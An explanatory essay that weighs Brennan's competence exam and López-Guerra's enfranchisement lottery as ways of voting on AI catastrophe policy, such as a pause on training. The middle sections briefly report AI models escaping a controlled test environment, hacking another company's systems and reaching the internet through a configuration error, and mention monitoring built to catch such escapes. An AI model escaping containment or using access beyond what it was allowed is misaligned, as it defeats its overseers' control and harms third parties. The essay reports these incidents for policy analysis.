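# Competence exams and enfranchisement lotteries for decisions about AI catastrophe

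## What the two designs are and what they would decide

A competence exam and an enfranchisement lottery are two proposals for changing who votes on a public question. A competence exam lets citizens vote only if they pass a test of relevant knowledge. An enfranchisement lottery randomly picks a small part of the public to learn about the question and then vote on it, and nobody else votes. Political philosophers developed both as replacements for universal suffrage in ordinary elections, because they thought many voters know too little about the choices in front of them. Both are forms of epistocracy, a term for systems that give more political power to citizens judged more knowledgeable, although the lottery doesn't select people for what they already know.

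AI catastrophe means harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Some people close to the technology think it fairly likely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. A decision to run such a risk, or to give up the benefits the technology might bring, affects everyone but depends on technical matters that few people have studied. This is why one might ask whether a better-informed electorate should make the decision. Philosophers proposed the exam and the lottery for electing representatives, not for decisions about AI, so anyone who wants to use either design here has to work out many details.

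### The competence exam

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) proposes a voter exam "akin to a driver exam". He argues that people who must live under high-stakes decisions have a right to competent decision-makers, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. Any citizen may take the exam, which covers basic social science and basic facts about the candidates, but only those who pass may vote. The exclusion need not be permanent, because Brennan thinks nearly anyone could qualify with enough effort. He expects companies to sell preparation classes, as they do for college entrance exams. He would also let the exam replace the voting age, so that a gifted child who passed could vote. The National Interest's *Against Democracy* describes a stricter version, in which citizens must also pass the test to run for office.

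How many people could vote would depend on the questions. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) quotes several sources of questions that Brennan suggested in a 2016 book. They include the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey with items on political knowledge, and the test that immigrants take to become US citizens. Brennan also suggested requiring a score of three or higher on the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which American secondary pupils take for university credit. The citizenship test covers simple facts that a person can memorise in a few evenings, whereas reaching that Advanced Placement score usually takes a course of study. The design does not specify which questions to use or what the pass mark should be. Part of the exam would also need rewriting for every election, because the candidates change.

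### The enfranchisement lottery

The political scientist Claudio López-Guerra first proposed the enfranchisement lottery in 2011. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* describes it in two steps. Before each election, the authorities hold a sortition, or random draw, that excludes all but a sample of the citizens who could vote under universal suffrage. The people in the sample, called pre-voters, cannot vote yet, because López-Guerra assumes that they know no more about the election than the citizens left out. They must first go through a competence-building process, which means teaching, expert hearings or discussion about the options on the ballot. Then they vote, and a new draw selects a different group for the next election.

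*Democracy and Disenfranchisement*, Flanders's review of López-Guerra's book, reports that the teaching is modeled on deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after briefing and discussion. The pre-voters would read briefing material, talk face to face and question experts, and the teaching would cover facts but not values. López-Guerra also sketches a quicker method for elections that turn on economic policy. Fifty randomly chosen professors of economics would score each candidate's proposals, and the pre-voters would learn the scores. He thinks they would not need to master the economics behind the scores, just as a parent does not need to become a neurologist to decide on a child's brain surgery.

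Pre-voters don't have to pass a test at the end of the process. López-Guerra accepts that more than a few will probably fail to take in what they hear, and they vote all the same. Citizens who want a vote can study for an exam, but studying doesn't improve their chances in the lottery. An engineer who has worked on AI safety for ten years would have no vote if she wasn't drawn, while a neighbour with no interest in the subject might have one. Flanders thinks that people who already know the subject could fairly complain about this. Teaching the whole electorate would remove the complaint, but López-Guerra rejects that as extremely expensive and less efficient. The advantage of the draw is that pre-voters have the same make-up as the public, whereas exam-passers may differ from it in class, race, sex or age.

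López-Guerra deliberately leaves many details of the lottery open so that readers compare the best workable lottery with the best workable alternatives. He does not specify the size of the sample, whether citizens who are drawn must serve, whether they are paid, whether their votes are made public, or who decides what they need to know. If service were voluntary and unpaid, for example, people with spare time and strong opinions would be more likely to accept, and the pre-voters would no longer resemble the public.

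### Arrangements that resemble them

Like the lottery, a citizens' assembly consists of randomly drawn people who hear evidence and deliberate. But an assembly usually makes recommendations, which a government may adopt or ignore, and the rest of the public keeps its votes. In the lottery, only the pre-voters vote. They also choose among options that somebody else has put on the ballot, whereas an assembly can often write its own proposals.

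Some writers would go further and replace elections with a legislature chosen by lot, a system that the philosopher Alexander Guerrero calls lottocracy. *Combining Lotteries and Voting* (Saunders 2011), a comment on López-Guerra's proposal, distinguishes choosing politicians at random from choosing voters at random. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* likewise treats a legislature chosen by lot and the enfranchisement lottery as separate proposals. López-Guerra's scheme changes only the electorate, so politicians still compete in elections.

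Two other proposals are similar to the exam. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, proposed plural voting, in which everyone has a vote and more competent citizens have extra ones. Kogelmann notes that the number might depend on a person's level of education. Brennan has described a simulated oracle, in which everyone votes, states their age, race, sex and so on, and takes a knowledge test. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if it had been fully informed. Kogelmann describes the simulated oracle differently, with those who do well on the test voting for themselves and also for the members of their demographic group who did not pass. Every citizen still fills in a ballot under both plural voting and the simulated oracle, but not under the plain exam.

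Brennan's list also includes an epistocratic veto, in which a council of citizens who have passed a test can strike down laws but cannot make them. Such a council could block a law that lifted a pause on AI development, but it could not order a pause.

### Which decisions about AI catastrophe could go to such voters

The smallest change to the published designs would be to let these voters elect the officials who regulate AI, such as the head of an agency that can halt training runs. (Training is the computing process that produces an AI model, and for the most advanced models it is long and very expensive.) Brennan's exam would then need questions about the candidates as well as AI, and López-Guerra's pre-voters would hear from the candidates.

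The voters could also decide the policy directly. They might set a limit on training that would hold until a later vote changed it, or settle the conditions for lifting a pause already in force. They might also vote on an acceptable level of risk. That is harder to put on a ballot, because voters would have to judge both how likely a catastrophe is under a given development plan, a factual question on which experts disagree, and how much risk a society should bear for the sake of new medicines or faster growth, which is a question of values. A knowledge test is clearly relevant to the first judgment and much less clearly relevant to the second. The answer would also be a number, so voters would have to rank a short list of risk ceilings, or each name a figure, with the median adopted.

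Neither design suits emergencies. In July 2026 AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI says it immediately paused some of its frontier models' work in its research clusters. No electorate could have acted that quickly. Officials need time to draw, summon and teach people for a lottery, or to write, hold and mark an exam. The facts are also incomplete during an incident, and a public briefing on an open security flaw could help an attacker. Voters can instead decide beforehand who may order an emergency halt, how long it lasts without further approval, and what has to happen before work restarts.

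To compare the two designs, suppose a country votes on whether to keep a pause on training AI systems above a stated capability level. The result of this example vote is binding, meaning the government must enforce it. The capability level is defined by what a system can do on agreed tests, not by its size. A "yes" vote keeps the pause until an independent body reports that the safeguards named on the ballot are in place and working. These safeguards might include monitoring that catches an AI agent trying to leave its test environment. A "no" vote ends the pause and returns the decision about training to the companies.

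With a competence exam, every citizen who had passed a test on AI could vote on this. With an enfranchisement lottery, perhaps a thousand people would spend some days on the question and then decide it for the country. In both cases, the voters would decide only whether training should wait for the safeguards to be inspected, and would not inspect them themselves. That reduces what they need to know, but it gives a lot of power to whoever appoints the independent body and draws up the list.

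A bill before the US Congress is fairly close to the example. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would ban such systems outright and pause other advanced development. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that training with more than 10^25 computing operations would trigger the pause, and that violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The threshold is therefore an amount of computation, not a capability. The pause would end once a federal safety and review process was running, while in the example it ends only when the safeguards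 have passed inspection.

### Who decides now

For now, the companies make these decisions. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks after the July break-out and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It restarted on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments and had fixed the flaws they found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses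 affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. If the example vote had been in force, with those safeguards on the list, OpenAI would have had to wait for that verification before restarting.

The US government has not taken over the decision. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Its commitments are voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and it seems to have no legal force (El Cronista, *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*). Trump then created a federal task force to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, but he has announced no role for it in enforcing the accord. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee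 after the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Later that month Sanders and other lawmakers were still calling for curbs on frontier AI.

### Public support as a condition

In October 2025, public figures from across the political spectrum signed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and under control, and strong public support for going ahead. They do not specify how to measure that support.

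Opinion polls are the usual way to measure what the public wants. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result cannot show how many people wanted only one of them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another survey, which found that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Neither figure shows how much the respondents knew about the subject, or whether they would change their answers after hearing a good argument for the other side.

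Election results are even harder to interpret. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, takes the November results as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself. Landes looks at the roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, about 33 of which passed with restrictions, and finds that voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. On this evidence Landes has the better case, since people can vote against a nearby data centre without holding any particular view on superintelligence. A direct vote on pausing AI would avoid the need to infer voters' views from results like these.

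The exam and the lottery would each provide such a vote, but the result might not reflect what the public thinks. Suppose that 68% of the public backs a pause, but only 45% of those who pass an exam on AI do. The exam-passers may have judged the question better, but it would be strange to call their verdict public support if most of the public had no vote. Pre-voters in a lottery start with the same mix of opinions as everyone else, but after a week of teaching they may no longer agree with the people they represent. A deliberative poll would record participants' opinions before and after the teaching without taking away anyone's vote.

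## The argument for a competence exam, and the main objections

A vote among people who passed the exam could go against what most of the public wants. This would probably not trouble Brennan, who argues that a majority has no right to impose a badly made decision on everyone else.

### Brennan's argument

The argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* begins with criminal trials. Brennan imagines three bad juries. The members of one pay no attention to the trial and convict anyway. Those of another convict because they believe a bizarre conspiracy theory, and those of the last convict a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. He then extends the point to elections:

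1. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, because a verdict can take away property, liberty or life and the defendant cannot refuse it.
2. Voters hold the same kind of power over other people. They choose the government, and the government enforces its decisions on everyone.
3. Citizens therefore have a right to a competent electorate.
4. Under universal suffrage many voters are ignorant or irrational about politics, which violates this right.
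5. A competence exam would also be somewhat unjust, but less so than universal suffrage.
6. Other things being equal, a country should therefore prefer the exam.

Most people would agree that defendants have a right to a competent jury. Brennan explains this right in terms of risk. A doctor who let a witch doctor choose a drug by reading letters in alphabet soup would wrong the patient even if the drug worked, because the method is so unreliable. The standard applies to each decision separately. Just as a jury's good record in earlier cases would not excuse a careless verdict, a country's good record in regulating aviation would not excuse a careless vote on AI.

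The comparison between jurors and voters is less secure, because a handful of jurors decide a case, whereas one voter among millions almost never changes a result. Brennan replies that a vote is a share of legal power even if it rarely changes the result. He says a verdict loses its authority if some of the jurors turn out to be racists, even when the others judged fairly. He adds that the small effect of each vote is part of the problem, since it gives people little reason to study the issues. A binding vote on an AI pause would be closer to a jury's verdict than an ordinary election is, because voters would decide the policy themselves instead of electing politicians to decide it.

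Still, an electorate might decide competently even if many of its members could not. In some mathematical models, the errors of ignorant voters cancel out and an informed minority settles the result. Brennan says that most democratic theorists now doubt that these models describe real elections. To support his low opinion of voters, he cites research such as Bryan Caplan's work on systematic mistakes about economics and Andrew Healy's finding that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. None of this concerns AI, so someone would have to show separately that the public is incompetent to vote on a pause.

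Brennan claims only that ignorant or unreasonable people should not have power over others. He does not claim that experts have a right to rule. A nutritionist may know what you ought to eat, but that does not give her the right to force you to eat it. In practice the difference between the two claims is small, because taking votes away from some citizens gives the rest more power.

Brennan also admits that an exam would be imperfect, and he compares it with the voting age. An age limit of 18 excludes some sensible 17-year-olds and admits many foolish adults, but few people think it a terrible injustice. He thinks a well-run exam would be about as unjust as the age limit, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of bad juries. He accepts that interest groups might capture the exam and that the results could then be worse than under universal suffrage, so he suggests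 trying it in one US state first.

### What the exam would screen for

Exam questions about social science and the candidates would screen out ignorant voters. They would screen out far fewer irrational or prejudiced voters, because a conspiracy theorist or a bigot can learn the expected answers and then vote as before. The jurors who believed the conspiracy theory and those who convicted the Muslim defendant might all have passed such an exam.

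Méndez (2021), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, finds no precise definition of competence in Brennan's work. In 2016 Brennan borrowed four conditions from medical ethics for deciding whether a patient is fit to make a choice about treatment. The patient must be aware of the relevant facts, understand them, see how they apply to their own case and reason about them properly. A written exam can check the first two. Méndez argues that to check whether people vote skilfully, examiners would need something like a series of voting exercises over time, to tell skill from luck. She thinks this would be too difficult and expensive.

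An exam would also exclude some people who could vote well. Brennan's own example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but has a clever and reasonable sister who does. If Sally votes as her sister recommends, she may vote competently and still fail the exam. On a technical question such as an AI pause, many people would likewise look for somebody they have good reason to trust.

### Existential risk as a reason to experiment

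In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons question equal voting rights on different grounds, using the theory of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined a group of people, whom he called the parties, choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing their place in it or which generation they belong to. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties have a reason to drop that requirement.

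An existential risk, as they use the term, threatens to wipe out humanity or trap it permanently in something like universal oppression. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk over the next century is roughly 1 in 6. The parties might belong to any generation, so they would choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. None of them would want earlier generations to have been careless about human survival, so they would care a great deal about which political systems reduce existential risk.

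Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always does this best. Most voters are ignorant about politics, because learning takes time and a single vote rarely changes anything. Many are also irrational, since following the evidence takes effort and can alienate friends who share their politics. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with visible benefits soon, and later generations cannot punish them for it.

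We can't wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which political system handles it best, so Porter and Gibbons judge systems by how well they promote informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. They doubt that democracy does well on that measure, and conclude that the parties have some reason to permit experiments with other systems. They compare the choice to betting on several kinds of horse race after seeing one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. A gambler can doubt that this horse will win every race without knowing much about the others.

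The experiments could include epistocracy, legislatures chosen by lot or a mixture of systems, as long as citizens kept their other basic liberties. Porter and Gibbons do not recommend any of these or claim to know that democracy would do worse. They allow that other considerations might outweigh theirs, such as Rawls's view that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, has only a small part in the argument. Porter and Gibbons think understanding that risk properly requires a good grasp of computer science, decision theory and other hard subjects, but they list it among the risks whose status people dispute and rely instead on less controversial examples, such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

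A critic could point out that existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than other countries. Porter and Gibbons answer that liberal institutions may explain these advantages better than equal voting rights do, and that today's authoritarian governments are not the alternatives they have in mind.

Their argument fits AI less well than it fits asteroids. Short-sighted politicians neglect risks that lie centuries away, but many warnings about AI concern the next few years. Voters do not seem to be neglecting AI risk either, judging by the Data for Progress poll. If the public is wrong about AI, it could be too cautious as easily as too relaxed. States would also learn less from trials than Porter and Gibbons hope. A trial would show how many people passed the exam and whether anyone had tampered with the questions, but not whether exam-passers are better at avoiding an AI catastrophe,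 because several years without one could be due to good judgment or good luck.

### The demographic objection

The demographic objection is that an exam would favour the groups whose members pass it most often. Surveys of political knowledge find gaps between groups, as Bhatia notes in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*. The philosopher David Estlund worries mainly about the quality of the decisions. He thinks people who pass might share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, even if they sincerely try to be fair. Adjusting the votes to restore each group's share would not fully answer him, because he thinks some biases may come with education itself.

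Brennan replies by comparing voters to surgeons. If members of an oppressed group rarely get to attend medical school, the injustice lies in their disadvantages, not in the rule that surgeons need medical degrees. This answers the complaint that the exam is unfair to those who fail it, and answers it well, but it does not address Estlund's worry about the decisions made by those who pass. A surgeon and her patient both want a successful operation, whereas voters often have to choose between the interests of different people. Brennan's better reply is that the voting age is open to the same suspicion. Adults might be biased against children and, for example, leave them with large public debts, but most people accept the age limit anyway.

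Bhatia thinks the two cases differ because voters cannot stop children from growing up, but they can keep other adults from becoming knowledgeable by leaving bad schools as they are. This could happen if the exam-passers merely lacked the energy for a reform that would dilute their own power, even if they were not especially selfish.

For a vote on AI, occupation might matter as much as race or sex. The people who found an exam on AI easiest would include employees of AI companies, whose pay may depend on training going ahead, and people who studied AI because it frightened them. Neither group resembles the public, and it is hard to say which way the two together would tilt the result.

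### What excluded citizens know

Méndez argues that exam-passers would lack some of the information they need. Epistocrats usually assume that ordinary voters want good things but choose the wrong policies to get them. Méndez distinguishes a policy's content (what it consists of) from its form (how officials carry it out). Exam-passers may well understand the content better. But people's views about form come from their daily lives, and because exam-passers would mostly belong to an elite, they would know little about what everyone else prefers. In the case of an AI pause, exam-passers might know which kinds of monitoring catch an AI agent trying to escape, but not how the pause would affect a nurse whose hospital had planned around new AI tools.

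One reply is that a government could survey the people without votes before each decision. The gap also seems narrower for AI catastrophe than for most policies, since nobody needs special experience to see that human extinction would be bad. But it remains wide for the costs of a pause, and for how much risk people would accept in return for cures or higher incomes.

Bhatia gives reasons to doubt that consultation would work well. Bhatia accepts that other people may sometimes judge a person's interests better than she does, but argues that they need to discuss those interests with her first. People in privileged positions tend to avoid such discussions because they might learn something that undermines their view of themselves as good people.

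Bhatia supports this with an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang. In the ordinary version, a player could take a high payment that left a second player with very little, or a slightly lower one that left the second player much better off. Players tended to choose the lower payment. In the modified version, the player did not know how her choice would affect the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Players were then more likely to take the higher payment, and most of those who acted selfishly chose not to find out.

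An exam would not detect this habit, because a person can know about an injustice, answer a question on it correctly and then avoid thinking about it when she votes. However, the players were only dividing money in a laboratory, and Bhatia admits there is much room for further research in real settings.

Taking away votes might make the avoidance worse. Nobody has to win over people who cannot vote, and Bhatia expects that labelling them incompetent would lead others to discount what they say. Someone with a lot to contribute to economic policy, for instance, might fail the exam because he does not know the structure of government, and people would then take his views on the economy less seriously. Mill thought that people without the vote could still influence voters through public debate, and Brennan argues that failing the exam implies nothing about a person's moral worth. Neither reply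 quite answers Bhatia's concern that voters would lose useful information. The enfranchisement lottery avoids the labelling, because the citizens it leaves out have not failed anything.

### Whether informed citizens reason better

Brennan's argument also assumes that people who know more about politics judge it better. *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons 2022) examines the evidence against this. In experiments by the political scientists Lodge and Taber, participants who scored higher on political knowledge were more likely to seek out arguments for their own side and spent more time attacking arguments for the other. Well-informed citizens also tend to be more partisan. An exam might therefore give power to the people least willing to change their minds.

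Gibbons, who also co-wrote the paper on Rawls, thinks that critics of epistocracy read too much into these studies. Lodge and Taber used a 17-item quiz, with questions such as what proportion of Congress can override a presidential veto, and counted the top half of participants as knowledgeable. Another study used only three questions. The results are therefore weak evidence about people with deep knowledge of economics or political science, although Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown such people to be more rational either. He also says that partisanship may cause both the knowledge and the bias, in which case learning facts does not itself make anyone biased. Lodge and Taber also found that the less informed participants held views about as extreme as those of the best informed.

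One remedy would be to test for rationality as well as knowledge. Examiners could check whether people change their minds when the evidence goes against them, or whether they can state an opponent's case fairly. Gibbons thinks this would probably cost too much and take too long for a whole electorate. General tests of careful thinking would be cheaper but might pick out the wrong people. He therefore considers the plain exam one of the designs most damaged by this problem. An enfranchisement lottery or a veto council involves few enough people to test them thoroughly. He also considers relying on institutions that already have a good record, such as independent central banks. An independent AI regulator would follow that model and would not require anyone to lose a vote.

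Democrats and Republicans gave fairly similar answers in the Data for Progress poll, so partisan bias may matter less in a vote on AI than in a presidential election. But people who have argued about AI for years may be just as attached to their side as partisans are to their party.

### Values and shared decisions

Some decisions about AI depend mainly on values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss who should choose the rules an AI system follows. An epistocratic approach takes the rules from philosophical theories or experts in ethics, while a democratic one takes them from the people the system affects. Whoever chooses has to identify the relevant reasons, judge how strong each one is and combine them into a verdict. Reasonable people disagree at every step and nobody can prove who is right, so experts cannot justify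 their rules simply by showing that the rules are correct. Supporters of the democratic approach hope that giving everyone a say would justify the rules in another way.

Steingrüber and Baum are not sure that an AI's values have to be chosen democratically. The most promising argument for this, in their view, is that experts who chose the values would illegitimately coerce the people who use the AI. But a supporter would have to show that an AI's values can coerce anyone, that this would be illegitimate, and that a democratic choice would prevent it when an expert choice could not. They lean towards combining democratic and expert choice. For example, the public might propose the reasons an AI should take into account, and experts might add to the list or veto some of them. On this view, an exam on AI would be useful for the technical part of a decision, but passing it would not give anyone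 a better claim to settle the values.

Estlund objects to any form of epistocracy. He argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, and that no ranking of citizens by competence can provide one. Brennan grants this for the sake of argument, but still thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice.

A competence exam might be objectionable even if it selected wise voters. Sean Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* argues, according to Stone's summary, that epistocracy would deny a people the opportunity for collective moral achievement. Donahue thinks this holds even for government by AI, where more common objections to epistocracy may not apply. The idea seems to be that citizens achieve something by making a good decision together, but not by merely living under one. A defender of the exam could answer that avoiding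 extinction matters more than who gets the credit, and that a people that dies out can't achieve anything more. But that answer depends on exam-passers making a catastrophe less likely, which nobody has shown. Donahue's objection also seems to count against the enfranchisement lottery, in which most citizens do not vote.

### Whether the jury analogy holds for AI catastrophe

Jurors judge a past event that witnesses may have seen, and new evidence sometimes shows later that the jury was wrong. No one has seen an AI catastrophe, and if voters lifted a pause that they should have kept, the proof might come too late to help. This difference does not defeat Brennan's argument outright, because the right to a competent jury concerns how jurors reach their verdict. A person can think as carelessly about a future event as about a past one, and it may be just as wrong to impose her decision on others.

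The difficulty is telling who is careless. Examiners can mark an answer wrong when experts agree on the right one. But experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, so an exam could not fairly fail a citizen for agreeing with one expert over another. Examiners could still ask what AI training is, or what a safeguard named on the ballot is supposed to do. People who could not answer would probably struggle to vote sensibly. But two people who answered everything correctly might still disagree completely about how likely a catastrophe is, and the exam would not show which of them had better judgment.

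Criminal courts also require jurors who are unsure to acquit. A vote on an AI pause has no agreed rule for doubt. Someone who fears extinction will say that companies must prove their systems safe before training resumes. Someone waiting for a new medical treatment may say that those who want to forbid the research must prove it dangerous. Two competent voters with the same knowledge and the same estimate of the risk could therefore vote differently.

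Jury selection looks more like López-Guerra's lottery than Brennan's exam. As Brennan himself notes, US courts draw potential jurors at random from the adults in an area and disqualify some for bias or certain kinds of incompetence. The rest learn about the case by hearing evidence from both sides at trial.

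## The argument for the enfranchisement lottery, and how it compares with the exam

López-Guerra wants to treat voters much like jurors, and in *Una alternativa al sufragio universal* (2016) he names the American jury as one model for the enfranchisement lottery. The other is British Columbia's 2004 assembly of randomly chosen citizens, who heard from experts and compared alternatives to the province's voting system.

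### What the draw changes and what the teaching changes

López-Guerra argues that if a large random sample of citizens voted without any teaching, the result would be the same as under universal suffrage, because the sample would resemble the public. Nobody could then complain that the draw had damaged their interests. If the result changes after the sample goes through the competence-building process, that process must be the cause, and he expects better-informed voters to choose at least as well as the whole public would have.

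A larger sample is likely to resemble the public more closely. López-Guerra imagines a draw of 1,000 people from 100 million. A group with 500,000 members would have five pre-voters on average, and a 99% chance of having between one and eleven. A group of 20,000, such as a country's AI researchers, would have none in about four draws out of five. Nearly all of these researchers would pass an exam on AI, and they would make up a larger share of the electorate than of the public.

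A small sample can also reverse the result of a close vote. If 52% of the public wanted to keep a pause on AI training, about one in ten random samples of 1,000 people would lack a majority for keeping it, even before any teaching. This would practically never happen if support were 68%, as in the Data for Progress poll. A sample of 100,000 would solve the problem even at 52%. López-Guerra allows for electorates that large, but teaching them would cost about a hundred times as much.

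The main reason for a draw is the cost of teaching every voter, as Saunders notes when he compares the lottery to Deliberation Day, Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin's proposal for a national day of discussion before an election. Teaching 1,000 people for five days takes 5,000 days of their time, while teaching 200 million people takes a billion days. No country would pay for that at every election, though one might conceivably do so once if it believed human survival was at stake.

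López-Guerra still has to show that the teaching would improve the result. In the 2016 paper he says this requires a standard for a good choice that nobody can reasonably dispute, and voters who tend to meet it when they are well informed. His example is honesty. Whatever your politics, an honest candidate from your side is better than a corrupt one, and you are more likely to avoid the corrupt one if you know his record. A vote on an AI pause also has an undisputed standard, since almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. But after a week of study, a voter may still not know which option would avoid it. Ending the pause might let a company build an AI it can't control, while keeping the pause might let a less careful country build one first.

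### How López-Guerra's verdict changed

In *The enfranchisement lottery*, López-Guerra (2011) compared the lottery with universal suffrage purely by their expected consequences. He thought the lottery would produce better-informed voters and better decisions. But people are more likely to see an election as fair when everyone can vote, and this helps to keep a country stable, so at first he concluded that universal suffrage seemed better on balance.

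His worry was that losers could easily call the draw rigged. Officials can recount votes repeatedly, but few people could check how a random draw works, and those who distrusted it would also distrust a second one. Even an honest draw can be biased. In the 2016 paper he mentions the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War, which was more likely to call up men born in certain months. A court let the results stand because nobody had intended the bias. In a lottery for votes, any bias could affect who wins the election.

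Keith Sutherland disputed the 2011 verdict in a commentary, also called *The Enfranchisement Lottery*. He pointed out that more Americans voted for Gore than for Bush in 2000 and that nobody rose up when Bush became president. López-Guerra replied in the comments that he had made only a tentative case, and that the lottery might be preferable in rich countries with a strong rule of law, such as Britain and the United States. He feared that where people distrust public institutions, the losing side might resort to violence.

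He also suggested a compromise he calls a nomination lottery, in which randomly drawn citizens would choose the candidates and then everyone would vote. For an AI pause, pre-voters could spend their week deciding which safeguards to put on the ballot, and the whole public could then vote on them. This would use the teaching for the most technical part of the decision, and everyone would keep their vote.

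By 2014 his verdict on the lottery was more favourable. Madeleine Pitkin's 2015 review of his book reports his conclusion that the lottery is morally acceptable in certain favourable conditions, although no country has to adopt it. The 2016 paper lists these conditions as the rule of law and high trust in public institutions, and gives Sweden as an example. In 2021 López-Guerra argued that, where the case for it is strongest, the lottery is "undefeated" by universal suffrage or by a competence exam, meaning that nobody has shown another voting system to be better overall. This modest claim partly reflects a lack of evidence, because no country has ever tried the lottery.

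The old worry about stability still applies to the United States. After the 2020 presidential election, Trump claimed fraud even though states could recount the ballots, and a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol. A lottery that few people understood would be easier to discredit, and the losers of a vote on AI would have strong motives to try. They might be companies that had spent billions on new models, or people who expected those models to kill them.

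### Equality and dignity

Some philosophers value democracy because it prevents citizens from dividing into superiors and inferiors. López-Guerra answers them by imagining a society that picks a few people at random to live as billionaires for 24 hours. He thinks nobody would look up to them or feel beneath them, because the position is brief and anyone might have it next. He says the same of voters chosen by lot. Niko Kolodny, who defends democracy as a way to prevent such divisions, allows that choosing officials by lot might be acceptable, and mentions the enfranchisement lottery when he says so.

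López-Guerra recognizes that a vote differs from a day of luxury because it has lasting effects on other people. He imagines a non-voter answering that the voters were just lucky and that she might be drawn next time. But there would be no next lottery if a vote led to human extinction, and in a large country she almost certainly wouldn't be drawn anyway. If the United States drew 1,000 people from 200 million every two years, a citizen's chance of being drawn at least once in sixty years would be about 1 in 6,700.

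In *Against Lottocracy*, Umbers (2018) argues that systems based on lotteries necessarily create objectionable inequalities that democracies avoid. The billionaires may seem harmless only because they have no power over anyone. If a country drew one citizen each day to be another's slave until midnight, most people would object, even though everyone ran the same risk and nobody stayed a slave for long. Voters chosen by lot also have some power over others, though far less than a slave-owner. Lever, another critic of political lotteries, notes that Umbers also objects on grounds of fair distribution. Drawing lots is a reasonable way to decide who gets a scarce kidney, but a country can give everyone a vote, so López-Guerra has to justify the lottery by the cost of teaching them all.

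He is more convincing about dignity. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that counting everyone's vote equally respects each person's capacity for judgment. People can have this capacity without knowing much, just as someone who has never studied law may be able to learn it. Telling them that they could never understand the question would be an insult. The lottery avoids this because it rests on the assumption that anyone can learn enough to vote. Brennan assumes much the same about his exam, but people who failed it repeatedly might find that hard to believe.

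A well-informed citizen might be insulted for the opposite reason, because the lottery treats her as unprepared. López-Guerra replies in the 2016 paper that nobody is ready to vote before the candidates have set out their plans and answered questions, just as nobody can judge a defendant before the trial. This answer is fair for an election but weaker for a vote on an AI pause, where the ballot might fit on one page and an AI safety engineer might already understand every line.

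### Mass participation and the democratic objection

Elections may also matter as occasions on which a whole people acts together. Emilee Chapman argues that voting is special because everyone is expected to take part, which makes the equal authority of all citizens visible. López-Guerra is willing to accept this as an account of what elections do in a democracy, but he denies that it shows why a country must have such occasions.

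Mill thought voting made people better citizens. López-Guerra borrows a reply from the political theorist Jon Elster, who argues that any such improvement is a by-product: people learn from taking part in politics only if they think the votes are a good way to decide something, so education cannot be the main reason for holding votes. Mill also warned that people who have nothing to do for their country will stop caring about it. López-Guerra finds no evidence for this. He can't imagine anyone giving up protests and newspapers because she would not be voting that year, and thinks some people might become more active, though he more or less admits that this is a guess too.

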